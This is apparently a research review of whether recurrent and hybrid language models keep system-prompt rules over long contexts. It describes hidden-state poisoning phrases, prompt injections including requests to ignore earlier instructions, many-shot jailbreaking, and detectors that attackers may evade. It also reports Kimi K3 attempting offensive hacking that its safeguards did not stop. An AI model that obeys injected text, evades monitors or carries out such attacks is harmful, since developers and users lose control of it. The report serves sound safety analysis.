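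A hybrid's recurrent layers are the same kind as those in a purely recurrent model, so they probably also write ordinary facts weakly. Allen-Zhu concludes that they mainly contribute knowledge and very short-range skills, while attention handles recall beyond a few hundred tokens. On this view, even much longer training is unlikely to let recurrent layers replace more than a sliding window of a few thousand tokens. Allen-Zhu outlines a hybrid experiment that could test this prediction but does not report a result. If the prediction is right, a hybrid's long-range recall depends on the minority of its layers that use attention, and changes to those layers could have a large effect.

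There is less evidence on how well hybrids infer rules, but most of it is encouraging. Park and colleagues' hybrids learned both sparse parity, which the transformer failed to learn, and the vector recall task, which Mamba failed to learn. It is less clear whether hybrids also have a bias toward recent examples. Jiang and colleagues derived this bias for a single Mamba layer, and an attention layer higher up could offset it by giving earlier examples more weight. One could test this by giving a matched hybrid and transformer the same contradictory examples in different orders. The result would matter for many-shot attacks because it might determine whether a few good examples at the end of a prompt can outweigh hundreds of bad ones before them.

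K3.1 Pro uses sparse attention, in which an index selects the tokens to attend to, while Kimi Linear's attention layers could attend to every token. Kimi Linear's results therefore do not show how well K3.1 Pro can recall information when its index does not select the relevant sentence.

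## Do they keep following instructions given early in a long prompt?

Developers usually put a model's standing rules in a system prompt, which comes before anything the user writes. It might tell a customer-service model never to reveal account details, or a coding agent never to delete files without asking. The model has to keep following these rules even when tens of thousands of tokens of conversation and documents separate them from its answer. A transformer still has the rules' keys and values in its cache, but a recurrent layer has only what is left of the rules in its state.

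There appears to be no published test of whether hybrids follow system prompts less reliably than matched transformers as the prompt grows. The existing evidence covers narrower abilities, mainly recalling early facts and following short prompts. It suggests that a recurrent state retains early text better than simple arithmetic implies, and that a hybrid's weak point may be its few attention layers.

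### How quickly a state fades

Suppose a recurrent layer keeps 90% of its state at each token. After 50 tokens, about 0.5% of the original content (0.9^50) is left. Fifty tokens is two or three sentences, so an early instruction would nearly vanish before the user finished a first question. At 99% per token, about 61% survives 50 tokens, but only 0.7% survives 500. To keep half of an instruction across 100,000 tokens, a layer would have to retain about 99.9993% at each token.

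A layer with a fixed rate of forgetting could retain an early rule, but it would retain everything else just as long, and its state would fill with clutter. *Alleviating Forgetfulness of Linear Attention by Hybrid Sparse Attention* (He and Garner, 2025) explains that early designs such as RetNet had no way to decide whether the current input was worth storing. Mamba and Gated DeltaNet compute their gates from each token, so they can learn to keep nearly all of their state while reading unimportant text. If 50 tokens follow the rule, and the layer keeps 99.9% of its state at each of 45 filler tokens and 90% at each of the other five, 56% of the rule remains.

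These gates are imprecise, though. Gated DeltaNet has one gate value per head, so it can't fade small talk without also fading a rule stored in the same head. In Mamba, the step size controls both writing and fading, so when a layer writes a later passage strongly, it weakens what came before, even if the two are unrelated.

### What Mamba recalls from the start of a text

In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave Falcon Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter recurrent model with no attention layers, lists of 8 to 128 statements such as "Mike likes Sara" and then asked about one of them. Accuracy was highest for statements near the beginning and end of the list, and lower for those in the middle. If the model's memory of a statement only faded as more text followed, accuracy would have been lowest for the first statement.

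To find out why the model could still recall early statements, they multiplied each channel's retention factors, the A_t of the Mamba update, over the whole text. They counted a channel as long-term memory if the product was at least 0.7 for more than 70% of its state entries. These channels clustered in a few layers, especially layer 17. In the three layers with the most such channels, they then set those channels' retention factors to zero while the model read the first statement. Recall of that statement fell sharply, while doing the same to an equal number of random channels made little difference.

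Mamba thus learned to retain text in the position where a system prompt usually sits, although nobody designed it to. However, the lists were short, with even 128 statements coming to only about 500 tokens. When Airlangga and colleagues inserted random tokens between the list and the question, accuracy fell for statements at every position. It fell most for the most recent statements, so their advantage seems to depend on the question following almost immediately.

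Transformers show the same U-shaped pattern, as Airlangga and colleagues note, partly because their attention tends to concentrate on the first few tokens. The causes differ, which could matter for instructions. If a transformer fails to use a rule in the middle of a prompt, the rule is still in the cache and a differently worded request may bring it back, whereas a purely recurrent model that has lost the rule from its state can't recover it through any later wording.

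### Does text at the end have the most influence?

Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, tried to measure how much each token affects what Mamba does next. They borrowed the idea of controllability from control theory, where it describes how far an input can steer the state of a system. Their influence score for token k is

I(k) = ‖C_k B_k‖ + Σ_(j>k) ‖C_j (A_(k+1) ⋯ A_(j−1)) B_k‖

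A, B and C are the terms of the Mamba update, so each item in the sum measures how strongly token k still affects the output at a later token j. The researchers average the result across layers.

Mabrok and Zafari applied the score to three Mamba models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, using short prompts with the critical text at the front or the back. One front-loaded prompt began with an instruction to translate a greeting. In the model with the highest scores, back-loaded prompts averaged 282 and front-loaded ones 254. Back-loaded prompts also scored higher in the other two models. Mabrok and Zafari concluded that the end of a prompt has the most influence on the next token, and advise putting critical instructions there.

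The numbers are weak evidence for this advice. Each one is an average over every token in the prompt and the generated text, so it doesn't isolate the instruction's influence. The two kinds of prompt also differed in wording, which could explain an 11% gap. In the same experiment, prompt tokens scored higher than the later tokens the model generated, which is hard to reconcile with a simple bias towards recent text. But that result is partly an artifact of the formula, because an early token has more later outputs to affect.

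The score also doesn't measure whether the models followed the instructions, and Mabrok and Zafari did not check this separately. A token can change the state a great deal without making the model do what the token's sentence asks. They also tested no transformers for comparison. Repeating an important rule near the end of a prompt is easy and may well help, but this study doesn't show that it does. If recent text did prove to have a strong influence, the user or a retrieved web page would usually have more influence than the developer, whose instructions tend to come earlier.

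### How reasoning training can damage long-range recall

A hybrid's long-range recall probably depends on its few attention layers, so damage to those layers could impair it. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that a common kind of training can cause such damage. To improve hybrids' mathematics, they fine-tuned them on chains of thought, which are worked solutions with each step written out. The models got better at mathematics but often much worse at finding information in long texts.

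They studied HypeNet models of three sizes and Jet-Nemotron-2B, all hybrids that researchers had converted from transformers. They measured recall with needle-in-a-haystack tests, and scores on the easiest version barely changed. The table gives results from two harder versions, in which the hidden item is a number or a long random identifier. The last column shows the effect of QK-Restore, the fix that Zhou and colleagues propose.

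| Model | Hidden item | Text length (tokens) | Before fine-tuning | After | With QK-Restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypeNet-9B | Number | 256,000 | 67.2% | 9.4% | 19.6% |
| HypeNet-9B | Identifier | 256,000 | 52.0% | 22.8% | 42.6% |
| HypeNet-5B | Identifier | 256,000 | 75.2% | 65.4% | 76.4% |
| HypeNet-2B | Identifier | 128,000 | 30.4% | 7.6% | 30.8% |
| Jet-Nemotron-2B | Number | 64,000 | 91.0% | 28.4% | 34.0% |

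This took only 100 training steps. The problem could go completely unnoticed in shorter texts. At 32,000 tokens, for example, HypeNet-9B's score for finding a number rose from 64.2% to 89.0%.

Zhou and colleagues trace the loss of long-range lookup to how attention layers learn. A layer's query and key weights determine which tokens it attends to. In a worked solution, each step depends mostly on the one just before it. The researchers model this as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one, and argue that the training signal for attention between two tokens then shrinks exponentially with the distance between them. Training therefore adjusts the query and key weights to suit nearby tokens. The same weights also handle distant tokens, so the model gets worse at retrieving from them.

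Their proof has a gap because it treats a bound on the signal's average, in which positive and negative values can cancel, as a bound on the signal's average size. But their measurements in HypeNet-2B show a roughly exponential decline. In the most affected layer of HypeNet-5B, 25 of 32 heads shifted their attention towards nearer tokens after the fine-tuning.

QK-Restore, a repair that follows from this account, copies the old query and key weights back into the attention layers, keeps all the other fine-tuned weights, and needs no further training. In HypeNet-2B, this raised the score for finding a number at 64,000 tokens from 81.8% to 91.2%, whereas restoring the value weights instead lowered it to 57.2%. That is good evidence that much of the damage is in the query and key weights. The repair is often partial, as the table shows, and it can undo some of the gains from fine-tuning. HypeNet-9B's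 score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 17.6% to 39.8% with fine-tuning and fell to 37.6% with the fix.

Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and answers, without chains of thought, did no comparable harm. HypeNet-9B's score for finding an identifier at 256,000 tokens rose from 52.0% to 86.8%, and it also became better at following instructions. Fine-tuning on chains of thought did not always cause damage. When Zhou and colleagues used a different set of chains of thought and tested coding, HypeNet-9B again lost much of its recall of numbers, but HypeNet-5B's score on the identifier test at 256,000 tokens rose from 75.2% to 91.4%. Applying QK-Restore then lowered that score to 79.4%.

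The problem also occurs in transformers. Mistral-7B fell from 81.0% to 4.8% on the identifier test at 64,000 tokens, and QK-Restore recovered almost nothing. Two Qwen2.5 transformers mostly kept their scores. Zhou and colleagues suggest that having many full attention layers protects such models, which is plausible but doesn't explain Mistral's drop. They also did not test hybrids trained from scratch, such as Qwen3.5 or Kimi K3, whose developers may have mixed long documents into later training. Because a model can't reliably follow a rule it can't find in its prompt, developers should still measure long-range recall on the finished model. A good score from before reasoning training may no longer hold.

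### Instruction-following scores in matched models

Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, two 7-billion-parameter models from the Allen Institute for AI, are the most closely matched public pair for comparing how well models follow instructions. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three quarters of Olmo 3's attention layers with Gated DeltaNet and kept the data and training largely the same. They then applied part of Olmo 3's post-training: fine-tuning on long reasoning traces, fine-tuning on direct answers, and preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. The benchmarks IFEval and IFBench measure whether a model meets requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum word count.

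| After this stage | IFEval, Olmo 3 | IFEval, Olmo Hybrid | IFBench, Olmo 3 | IFBench, Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning traces | 77.9 | 80.4 | 30.0 | 31.6 |
| Direct answers | 81.7 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 29.0 |
| Preference optimisation | 82.0 | 80.5 | 29.3 | 33.3 |

The hybrid scores slightly lower on one test and somewhat higher on the other. Each architecture had only one full-scale training run, so gaps this size are hard to separate from chance. The post-training data may also suit one model better than the other. Nathan Lambert, who led post-training, guessed on Interconnects that a different base model may need different teacher models to generate its training examples.

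Merrill and colleagues replaced only sliding-window layers, so both models have the same share of full attention. Once a system prompt is outside the window, Olmo 3's windowed layers cannot attend to it directly, while the hybrid's recurrent layers may still retain some of its information. This could even favour the hybrid in long conversations, and it scored higher on long-context recall (76.9 against 70.9 at 64,000 tokens, with the same method of extending the context).

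In *Priming*, Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues at Amazon (2026) converted half the attention layers of Qwen3 transformers into recurrent ones, then gave these hybrids and the original transformers the same reasoning fine-tuning. The hybrids scored slightly lower on IFBench at both sizes tested. At 8 billion parameters, the transformer scored 39.7, a Gated DeltaNet hybrid 37.8, and a hybrid with a more elaborate recurrent layer 39.0. At 32 billion, the transformer scored 49.0 and the hybrid 48.2.

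Such scores are a poor guide to performance on long prompts, as a side experiment in the same work shows. The researchers chose which attention layers to keep either at regular intervals or by testing which ones mattered most for long texts. On short instruction-following tests, the two kinds of hybrid averaged 75.2 and 74.9, against 77.8 for the transformer. When they had to reproduce strings from a text of 128,000 tokens, the hybrids with regularly spaced attention layers reached 41% of the transformer's score and the others reached 89%.

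The order of material within a short prompt affects both Olmo models. Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *Rotation Is Not Enough*, gave them questions with six answer options and averaged each model's predictions over six rotations of the list. Starting the rotations from a different order still changed the answer in 27.5% of comparisons for Olmo 3 and 23.3% for Olmo Hybrid. The hybrid was also more accurate, which may be why its answers changed less often. Reordering answer options also differs from changing where a rule appears in the prompt.

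Merrill and colleagues write that they have not considered what the change of architecture means for safety. Their models are public, so others could test whether they keep following early instructions. A researcher would put a rule in the system prompt, add between zero and 60,000 tokens of unrelated conversation, and then make a request that the rule forbids. Asking the model to repeat the rule in a separate run would help distinguish forgetting the rule from failing to follow it. The researcher would need to choose the numerical settings carefully, because Olmo Hybrid's scores drop steeply under some common ones. Merrill and colleagues suspect this happens because rounding errors build up in the model's state, which very long prompts could make worse.

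## Can later text erase what the model was told?

A fixed-size memory has to lose some information over a long text, as Hossain, Logan and colleagues point out in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*. An attacker may be able to cause such losses deliberately with a passage of only a few words, perhaps buried in a web page or a job application, that overwrites much of the recurrent state. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) call this hidden state poisoning in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*. The model could then lose a developer's earlier rule or access restriction, even if the passage contains no harmful request.

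Le Mercier and colleagues present the erasure of earlier text by later text as a weakness that transformers do not share. In their experiments, short phrases can make a small Mamba model worse at recalling earlier text, usually by a few percentage points. Hybrid models mostly kept their recall. The evidence that recurrence causes the problem is incomplete.

### How a few words could overwrite a state

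Mamba's step size controls both fading and writing, so a token with a large step size shrinks the old content and adds a large new term. The shrinkage compounds when several such tokens come in a row. If each one keeps 30% of the state, four leave about 0.8% of the original content and ten leave about 0.0006%.

Le Mercier and colleagues express this as a bound. Suppose that each token in a passage keeps at most a fraction ρ of the state, and that the last token adds a term of size m. If the state had size ‖h‖ before the passage, the new term outweighs everything left from before once the passage's length L satisfies

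L > log(‖h‖ / m) / (−log ρ)

If the old state is 100 times as large as the new term and ρ is 0.3, four tokens are enough. If ρ is 0.99, it takes 459. The proof shows that a long enough passage will work, but the length needed depends on the trained model. The slowest-fading part of the state determines ρ, and Airlangga and colleagues found channels in Falcon Mamba that keep most of their contents across a whole list of statements. A hostile passage might clear the rest of the state and leave those channels largely intact.

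In Mamba-2, everything stored in a head fades at the same rate, so a single token can clear the head evenly. But an attacker has to clear many heads at once.

The bound also describes only one layer, and a Mamba model has dozens, each with its own state. Le Mercier and colleagues confirmed that a short passage can overwrite nearly all of the first layer's state. But most of the passages that overwrote it most completely harmed recall less than ordinary phrases did, so clearing one layer's state is evidently not enough to erase the information from the whole model.

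The same reasoning should apply to the gates in Gated DeltaNet and KDA. Kimi K3 limits how much its gate can shrink the state in one step, but two steps at that limit would leave only 0.005% of it. Le Mercier and colleagues tested only models with Mamba or Mamba-2 layers, so their results don't show whether any short text would push the gates of K3 or Qwen3.5 that low.

Attention layers don't have this weakness, because later text cannot shrink the keys and values already in the cache. It can still draw attention weight away from an earlier sentence, which may be enough to change the answer. Hybrids are partly protected too, because their attention layers have already stored the earlier text by the time a hostile passage arrives, including whatever the recurrent layers below had contributed to it.

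### What the phrases did to recall

To measure the effect, Le Mercier and colleagues built a benchmark called RoBench-25 from the abstracts of 120 papers at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. Each abstract comes with two true-or-false questions about its details, one with each answer. In the main test, a prompt contains a target abstract, then either a hostile phrase or nothing, then six unrelated abstracts, and finally the questions about the target. The researchers ran 120 draws, so each abstract was the target once in every condition.

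They wrote seven phrases in plain language, modelled on known prompt injections, without using the models' weights. Because guessing gets half the answers right, they report a skill score that counts only accuracy above 50%:

skill = max(0, (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5)

The main comparison is between Mamba-2.8b and Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size trained on the same data. Neither model was instruction-tuned. The phrases reduced Mamba's skill score by 62% on average but did not reduce Pythia's.

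| Model | Type | Skill score without a phrase | With a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8b | Recurrent | 0.23 | about 0.07 to 0.2 |
| Pythia-2.8b | Transformer | close to 0 | no average fall |
| SmolLM3-3B | Transformer, instruction-tuned | 1.000 | 0.996 or higher |
| Mamba-2, 2.7 billion parameters | Recurrent | 0.117 | 0.058 to 0.267 |
| Jamba 1.7 Mini | Hybrid, instruction-tuned | 0.992 to 1.000 | 0.992 to 1.000 |
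| Nemotron 3 Nano | Hybrid, instruction-tuned | 0.892 | 0.683 to 1.000 |

The 62% fall sounds dramatic partly because Mamba's recall was already poor. Without a hostile phrase, it answered 61.5% of the questions correctly. Five of the seven phrases made its recall slightly worse, lowering accuracy by a statistically significant 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points, and the other two made no significant difference.

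The first version of the paper reported an even larger fall of 71%, partly because of a scoring error. For one phrase, the code cut the first letter off every answer, turning "True" into "rue", and so marked every answer wrong. Mamba had answered 59.7% of those questions correctly. The same error affected transformers' scores, and in a follow-up experiment it made 38 of 146 phrases look like devastating attacks. Le Mercier and colleagues excluded those phrases from their analysis.

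In the follow-up experiment, the most damaging phrase stated that the earlier content was gone, and it lowered Mamba's accuracy by 7.5 points. A phrase with the same structure stated that the content was safe, yet it still lowered accuracy by 5.4 points. Most of the drop therefore came from the phrase's form, which imitated an answer the model had already given, rather than from a request to forget.

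Instructions gave little protection. A warning at the start of the prompt made both Mamba and Pythia less accurate, possibly because it added text to process. A reminder just before the questions helped somewhat, but it named the relevant abstract without repeating it, so it could not restore what the state had lost. A developer could repeat a short rule in full after each untrusted document to write it into the state again.

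The results for Mamba-2 are less clear. Four of the seven phrases lowered its score and three raised it, one of which more than doubled it. Each score is based on about 240 answers, so chance could easily shift it by 0.06. In another experiment aimed at Mamba-2, 37 of 95 phrases reduced the score to zero. A score of zero means accuracy of 50% or less, and Mamba-2 had started at about 56%.

Jamba is a 52-billion-parameter hybrid in which seven of every eight layers are Mamba layers. None of the seven phrases reduced its recall. Nemotron 3 Nano, which has a larger share of attention layers, did at least as well with six of the phrases as without any. The seventh lowered its score from 0.892 to 0.683, which corresponds to a drop in accuracy from about 95% to 84%. A small share of attention layers seems to protect recall well, though not perfectly, at least in prompts of around 2,000 tokens.

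### Is recurrence really the cause?

Pythia is a poor control despite its matching size and data, because it was close to guessing even without a hostile phrase and so had almost no recall to lose. Le Mercier and colleagues recognised this problem and added SmolLM3-3B, which answered almost everything correctly with or without the phrases. This shows that a transformer with good recall can withstand them. But SmolLM3 is instruction-tuned and Mamba-2.8b is not, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. The researchers knew of no instruction-tuned Mamba of similar size.

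The phrases might also have worked without erasing anything from the model's state. A model without instruction tuning only continues text. If the prompt appears to contain the end of one exchange, a plausible continuation may depend less on the text before it, even if the state still holds that information. Harmless wording did nearly as much damage, which fits this explanation as well as it fits overwriting.

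Swapping step sizes between prompts, as Yarden and colleagues did with phone books, could help show why a hostile phrase disrupts recall. A researcher would keep the phrase but give its tokens the step sizes of a neutral phrase. If recall came back, the phrase had probably been overwriting the earlier text. If recall did not come back, the model was probably responding to what the phrase appeared to mean.

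Le Mercier and colleagues found one input that reduced Jamba's recall to the level of guessing, but it did the same to Pythia, which has no recurrent state. The input contained a reserved control symbol, and such symbols can also disrupt attention. Three instruction-tuned transformers, SmolLM3 and two Llama models, kept their recall. Nemotron, also a hybrid, was unaffected by the control symbol on its own. The researchers describe this as a mixed failure that is not specific to recurrence.

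Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid would make a fairer test because they are closely matched and can both follow instructions. Testing them would also provide evidence about Gated DeltaNet, which is more common in current hybrids than the original Mamba layer.

### Does it make prompt injection easier?

Le Mercier and colleagues base their case about large hybrids mainly on prompt injection. They used an existing benchmark in which a model has one task, such as judging whether a review is positive, but the text it processes contains instructions for a different task. The attack success value measures how well the model performs the injected task, from 0 to 1. The benchmark includes several ways of injecting the task, and the researchers treat all of them combined as similar to a state-poisoning phrase.

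| What comes before the injected task | Jamba 1.7 Mini | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.490 | 0.403 | 0.272 |
| Formatting characters | 0.565 | 0.467 | 0.388 |
| A request to ignore earlier instructions | 0.612 | 0.498 | 0.142 |
| A fake answer to the original task | 0.713 | 0.380 | 0.398 |
| All three | 0.743 | 0.510 | 0.165 |

The combined version raised success from 0.490 to 0.743 on Jamba and from 0.403 to 0.510 on the smaller Llama, but lowered it from 0.272 to 0.165 on the larger Llama. Le Mercier and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack exploits Jamba's recurrent layers.

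The results for the separate components suggest a different reading. A fake answer alone multiplied success by 1.46 on both Jamba and the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which has no recurrent layers. The absolute increase was larger on Jamba (0.223 against 0.126), but Jamba started from a higher level. The combined version backfired on the larger Llama because it included a request to ignore earlier instructions, which on its own cut success almost in half. The researchers give this explanation in a footnote. Much of the contrast between the two models therefore comes from how they respond to that request, which may depend on how their developers trained them to handle prompt injections.

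Forgetting also does not easily explain the results of both benchmarks. Several RoBench-25 phrases imitated an earlier answer, as the injection benchmark's fake answers do, but they did not reduce Jamba's recall. Jamba may still have had access to the original instructions through its attention layers, and carried out the injected task because the prompt made the original one look finished.

Jamba's users are exposed to the risk of prompt injection whether the cause is its recurrent layers or its training. An injected task succeeded about half the time with no introduction, and nearly three quarters of the time with the combined introduction.

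Promptfoo's *Underestimated LLM Security Flaws* describes another comparison, in which Mamba-based models were worse than Llama 3.2 at resisting indirect or disguised injections. One of the Mamba-based models, Llamba-3B, was distilled, meaning it learned by imitating another model. Distillation might weaken a model's defences whatever its architecture, so this comparison doesn't settle what caused the difference either.

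### Detecting an attack from inside the model

If a hostile passage changes a model's internal activations in a recognisable way, a monitor could catch it before the model answers. Researchers have proposed two such monitors.

*CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) runs each document through a separate copy of Mamba-2.8b before the main model reads it. For every token, the detector collects up to 409 numbers from the outputs of Mamba's layers, and a set of decision trees uses them to classify whether the token belongs to a hostile phrase. The trees classify each token from its own numbers alone, which makes it harder for them to memorise whole phrases. Because the detector is separate from the main model, it can screen documents for any model, including a transformer.

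The researchers trained and tested CLASP on 2,483 résumés, imagining a company that uses a language model to screen applicants. Each résumé appeared in three versions: unchanged, with one or two hostile phrases added, and with harmless phrases of similar form in the same places.

*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) monitors the recurrent update itself. At each token, the detector finds the largest retention factor in a layer, which belongs to the part of the state that fades most slowly. If even this factor is close to zero, the layer is losing nearly everything it had stored. The full version combines readings from all 24 layers of a Mamba model with 130 million parameters.

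The table gives each detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The CLASP scores are for whole documents.

| Detector | Test | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CLASP | Familiar phrases in new résumés | 99.3% |
| CLASP | One phrase left out of training | 96.9% |
| CLASP | A whole group of phrases left out | 91.6% on average, 82.2% at worst |
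| SpectralGuard | Attacker unaware of the detector | 96.1% |
| SpectralGuard | Attacker who imitates normal readings | 84.2% |
| SpectralGuard | Attacks transferred to Zamba2, a hybrid | 89.1% |

CLASP is less accurate at marking which tokens are hostile. Its F1 score for individual tokens was 95.9% on familiar phrases and averaged 79.2% when a whole group of phrases was left out of training. It processes about 1,000 tokens per second on 32 processor cores, so an average résumé takes a little over a second.

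It is less clear what CLASP has learned to detect. Le Mercier and colleagues labelled 15 phrases as hostile and 15 as harmless, but the corrected RoBench-25 results do not fully support those labels. At least two of the hostile phrases had no significant effect on Mamba's recall, and one of the "harmless" phrases is the version that lowered Mamba's score by 5.4 points. CLASP may therefore be detecting text that sounds like an attack, which is still useful, rather than damage to the model's state.

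The scoring error may also have exaggerated the signal that inspired CLASP. Le Mercier and colleagues reported a correlation of −0.97 between Mamba's skill score and the size of one layer's output, across the seven phrases and the condition with no phrase. Recalculated from their published figures, the correlation is the same if the wrongly scored phrase keeps its score of zero, but only about −0.5 if that score is corrected to about 0.2. Other experiments in the paper also link these outputs to poor recall, so the signal may be real but weaker than it first appeared.

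CLASP's tests covered only résumés, and no attacker tried to evade it. Its precision implies that it wrongly flagged about four in every 1,000 résumés without a hostile phrase. It had particular trouble with semicolons, dashes and the word "I". Le Mercier and colleagues warn that such errors could affect applicants with certain writing styles or language backgrounds more than others, and recommend that a person review every flagged résumé.

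False alarms are a bigger problem for SpectralGuard. The full version caught 98% of attacks but flagged 6% of harmless prompts. If one prompt in a hundred were an attack, about six out of seven alarms would be false. A simpler version that monitors a single layer flagged 67% of harmless prompts. The full version also makes text generation about 15% slower.

Bonetto argues that monitoring a model's output can never be enough, because an attacker can always find an input that empties the model's state while the output still looks normal. But the proof assumes that the attacker's search succeeds, so it does not establish that such an input always exists.

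The experiments also have serious problems. Tests on larger Mamba models, which followed the same protocol as the main test, used Wikipedia text as the harmless prompts and shuffled words as the attacks. A detector could tell these apart without measuring memory loss. When Bonetto ran a similar test on GPT-2, a transformer, a control based only on the wording separated the two groups perfectly. Bonetto therefore drew no conclusion from that test about whether the attack is specific to recurrent models.

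Some of the other figures are hard to believe. Bonetto reports that the 130-million-parameter Mamba solved 61% of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K and 48% of the programming tasks in HumanEval, far more than one would expect from such a small model without instruction tuning. In another experiment, capping the retention factors of a single layer at 0.99 reduced accuracy from 100% to 2%. The cap removes at most an extra 1% of that layer's state per token, so it probably disrupted the model in some other way.

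## Are they easier to jailbreak, and does safety training carry over?

Published jailbreak rates can't show whether recurrent or hybrid models are easier to attack, because released models differ far more in their safety training than in their architecture. One hybrid ranked among the three safest models in a large comparison, while another hybrid's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. Safety training seems to carry over. A method that teaches models to ignore prompt injections worked about as well on two hybrids as on a transformer. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether a model's refusals survive conversion from a transformer to a recurrent or hybrid model.

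### Jailbreak rates across released models

In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), Li, Zhen and colleagues at Huawei tested 32 open-weight models from 13 families. They used five sets of harmful requests, 56 jailbreak techniques, and four attacks that add text imitating a model's own reasoning, making 4.6 million calls in all. Another model, Qwen3Guard, judged the responses. It counted a reasoning model's response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was harmful.

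The three safest models were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, which are transformers, and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, a hybrid with three recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. So a model with mostly recurrent layers can resist jailbreaks better than most transformers of its time.

The result does not show that recurrence improves safety. Qwen3-Next's Instruct version, which answers without reasoning at length first, was considerably less safe. The two versions have the same layers and started from the same base model, so the gap must come from post-training and the use of reasoning. Li and colleagues found a similar gap between the two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a transformer. They decline to credit any architecture with better safety because developers' safety data and training methods are not comparable. The result also calls for caution because the judge, Qwen3Guard,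 comes from the same company as Qwen3-Next, so both may reflect the same assumptions about what counts as unsafe.

The two most closely matched models in the study are the Thinking versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-Next, which Qwen released two months apart in 2025. The table gives their attack success rates on SorryBench, one of the study's five sets of requests, when the attacker adds text that imitates the start of a helpful chain of reasoning.

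| Position of the added text | Qwen3-30B-A3B Thinking (transformer) | Qwen3-Next Thinking (hybrid) | Average of nine reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the user's prompt | 2.0% | 5.8% | 11.8% |
| Start of the model's response | 15.2% | 10.5% | 32.5% |

The hybrid did worse in one position and better in the other. It is larger, and its training data may differ, so we can't infer much about its layers from either gap.

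Across all 32 models, the strongest version of the attack raised success rates by 35 to 41 percentage points when the text was added at the start of the response, but by only 3 to 5 points when it was added at the end of the prompt. These positions are separated only by a few special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The added text is about equally recent in both, so a bias towards recent text can't explain the difference. Models seem to learn in training to treat text in their own turn as part of an answer they have already begun.

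Other weaknesses appear across architectures. Encoding a harmful request so that it no longer looks like ordinary text multiplied the attack success rate by 4.4 on Qwen3-Next Thinking and by 4.1 on GPT-OSS-20B. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested older models and found that one attack succeeded 98% of the time on both the recurrent Falcon Mamba and the transformer Mistral-7B, but 32% of the time on the hybrid Zamba2 and 25% on the transformer Llama 3.1.

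### The Kimi K3 assessment

Kimi K3 looks much less cautious than Qwen3-Next. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested K3's hacking abilities in July 2026, a week after its launch. They reported that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or carry out offensive cyber operations (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

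One test simulated a corporate network attack that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable US models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. On a 41-task benchmark of exploit development, K3 scored 32%, but it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target. The strongest models did so in about 20 tasks.

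These results show what K3 can do and whether it will try. They do not compare its safeguards with a transformer's, because the institutes tested the closed US models with their system-level safeguards switched off. The institutes do not mention using a jailbreak, and K3 attempted the tasks it was set, which suggests that Moonshot did not train it to refuse such work or add an effective filter. A developer could make the same choice for a transformer.

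The Huawei and government results don't contradict each other either. Li and colleagues mostly measured whether models would write harmful text, while the institutes gave K3 tools and a technical goal. A model could refuse the first kind of request and accept the second.

Running the same jailbreaks on Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, after the same stage of post-training, would give better evidence about the effect of architecture than adding more models to either study. The test should also count refusals of harmless requests, since a model can lower its attack success rate by refusing more requests of every kind.

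### Would a fixed-size state weaken many-shot jailbreaking?

Many-shot jailbreaking fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, which leads the model to continue the pattern even though it has learned to refuse. Among common attacks, this one gives the clearest theoretical reason to expect a difference between architectures, because it depends on how the model accumulates information from a long prompt.

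The attack gets stronger in a regular way. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, describe earlier work by Anil and colleagues, who found that it follows a power law:

L(n) ≈ C n^(−k)

Here n is the number of examples, and L is the negative log-probability of the harmful answer, which falls towards zero as that answer becomes more certain. C and k are constants for a given model and type of request. Every doubling of n divides L by the same factor. If k were 0.2, each doubling would cut L by 13%, and going from one example to 256 would cut it by two thirds. On a plot with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope −k.

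Ackerman and Panickssery found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, which was highly susceptible by 48 examples. Fine-tuning the model on about 4,000 conversations, including attacks that ended in a refusal, almost eliminated successful attacks at 48 examples. It also slowed the rate at which attacks became more effective as examples were added. Earlier work had suggested that fine-tuning only raises the number of examples needed without changing this rate, so that an attacker could still get through by adding more. For one type of harmful request, Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the attack would now need about 256 examples, four times as many as fit in the context length they used.

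In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the internal activations for one harmful request in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B while adding more examples before it. With one example, the activations lay among those of other harmful requests. As the number of examples grew, the activations moved step by step, and with 16 examples they lay among those of harmless requests.

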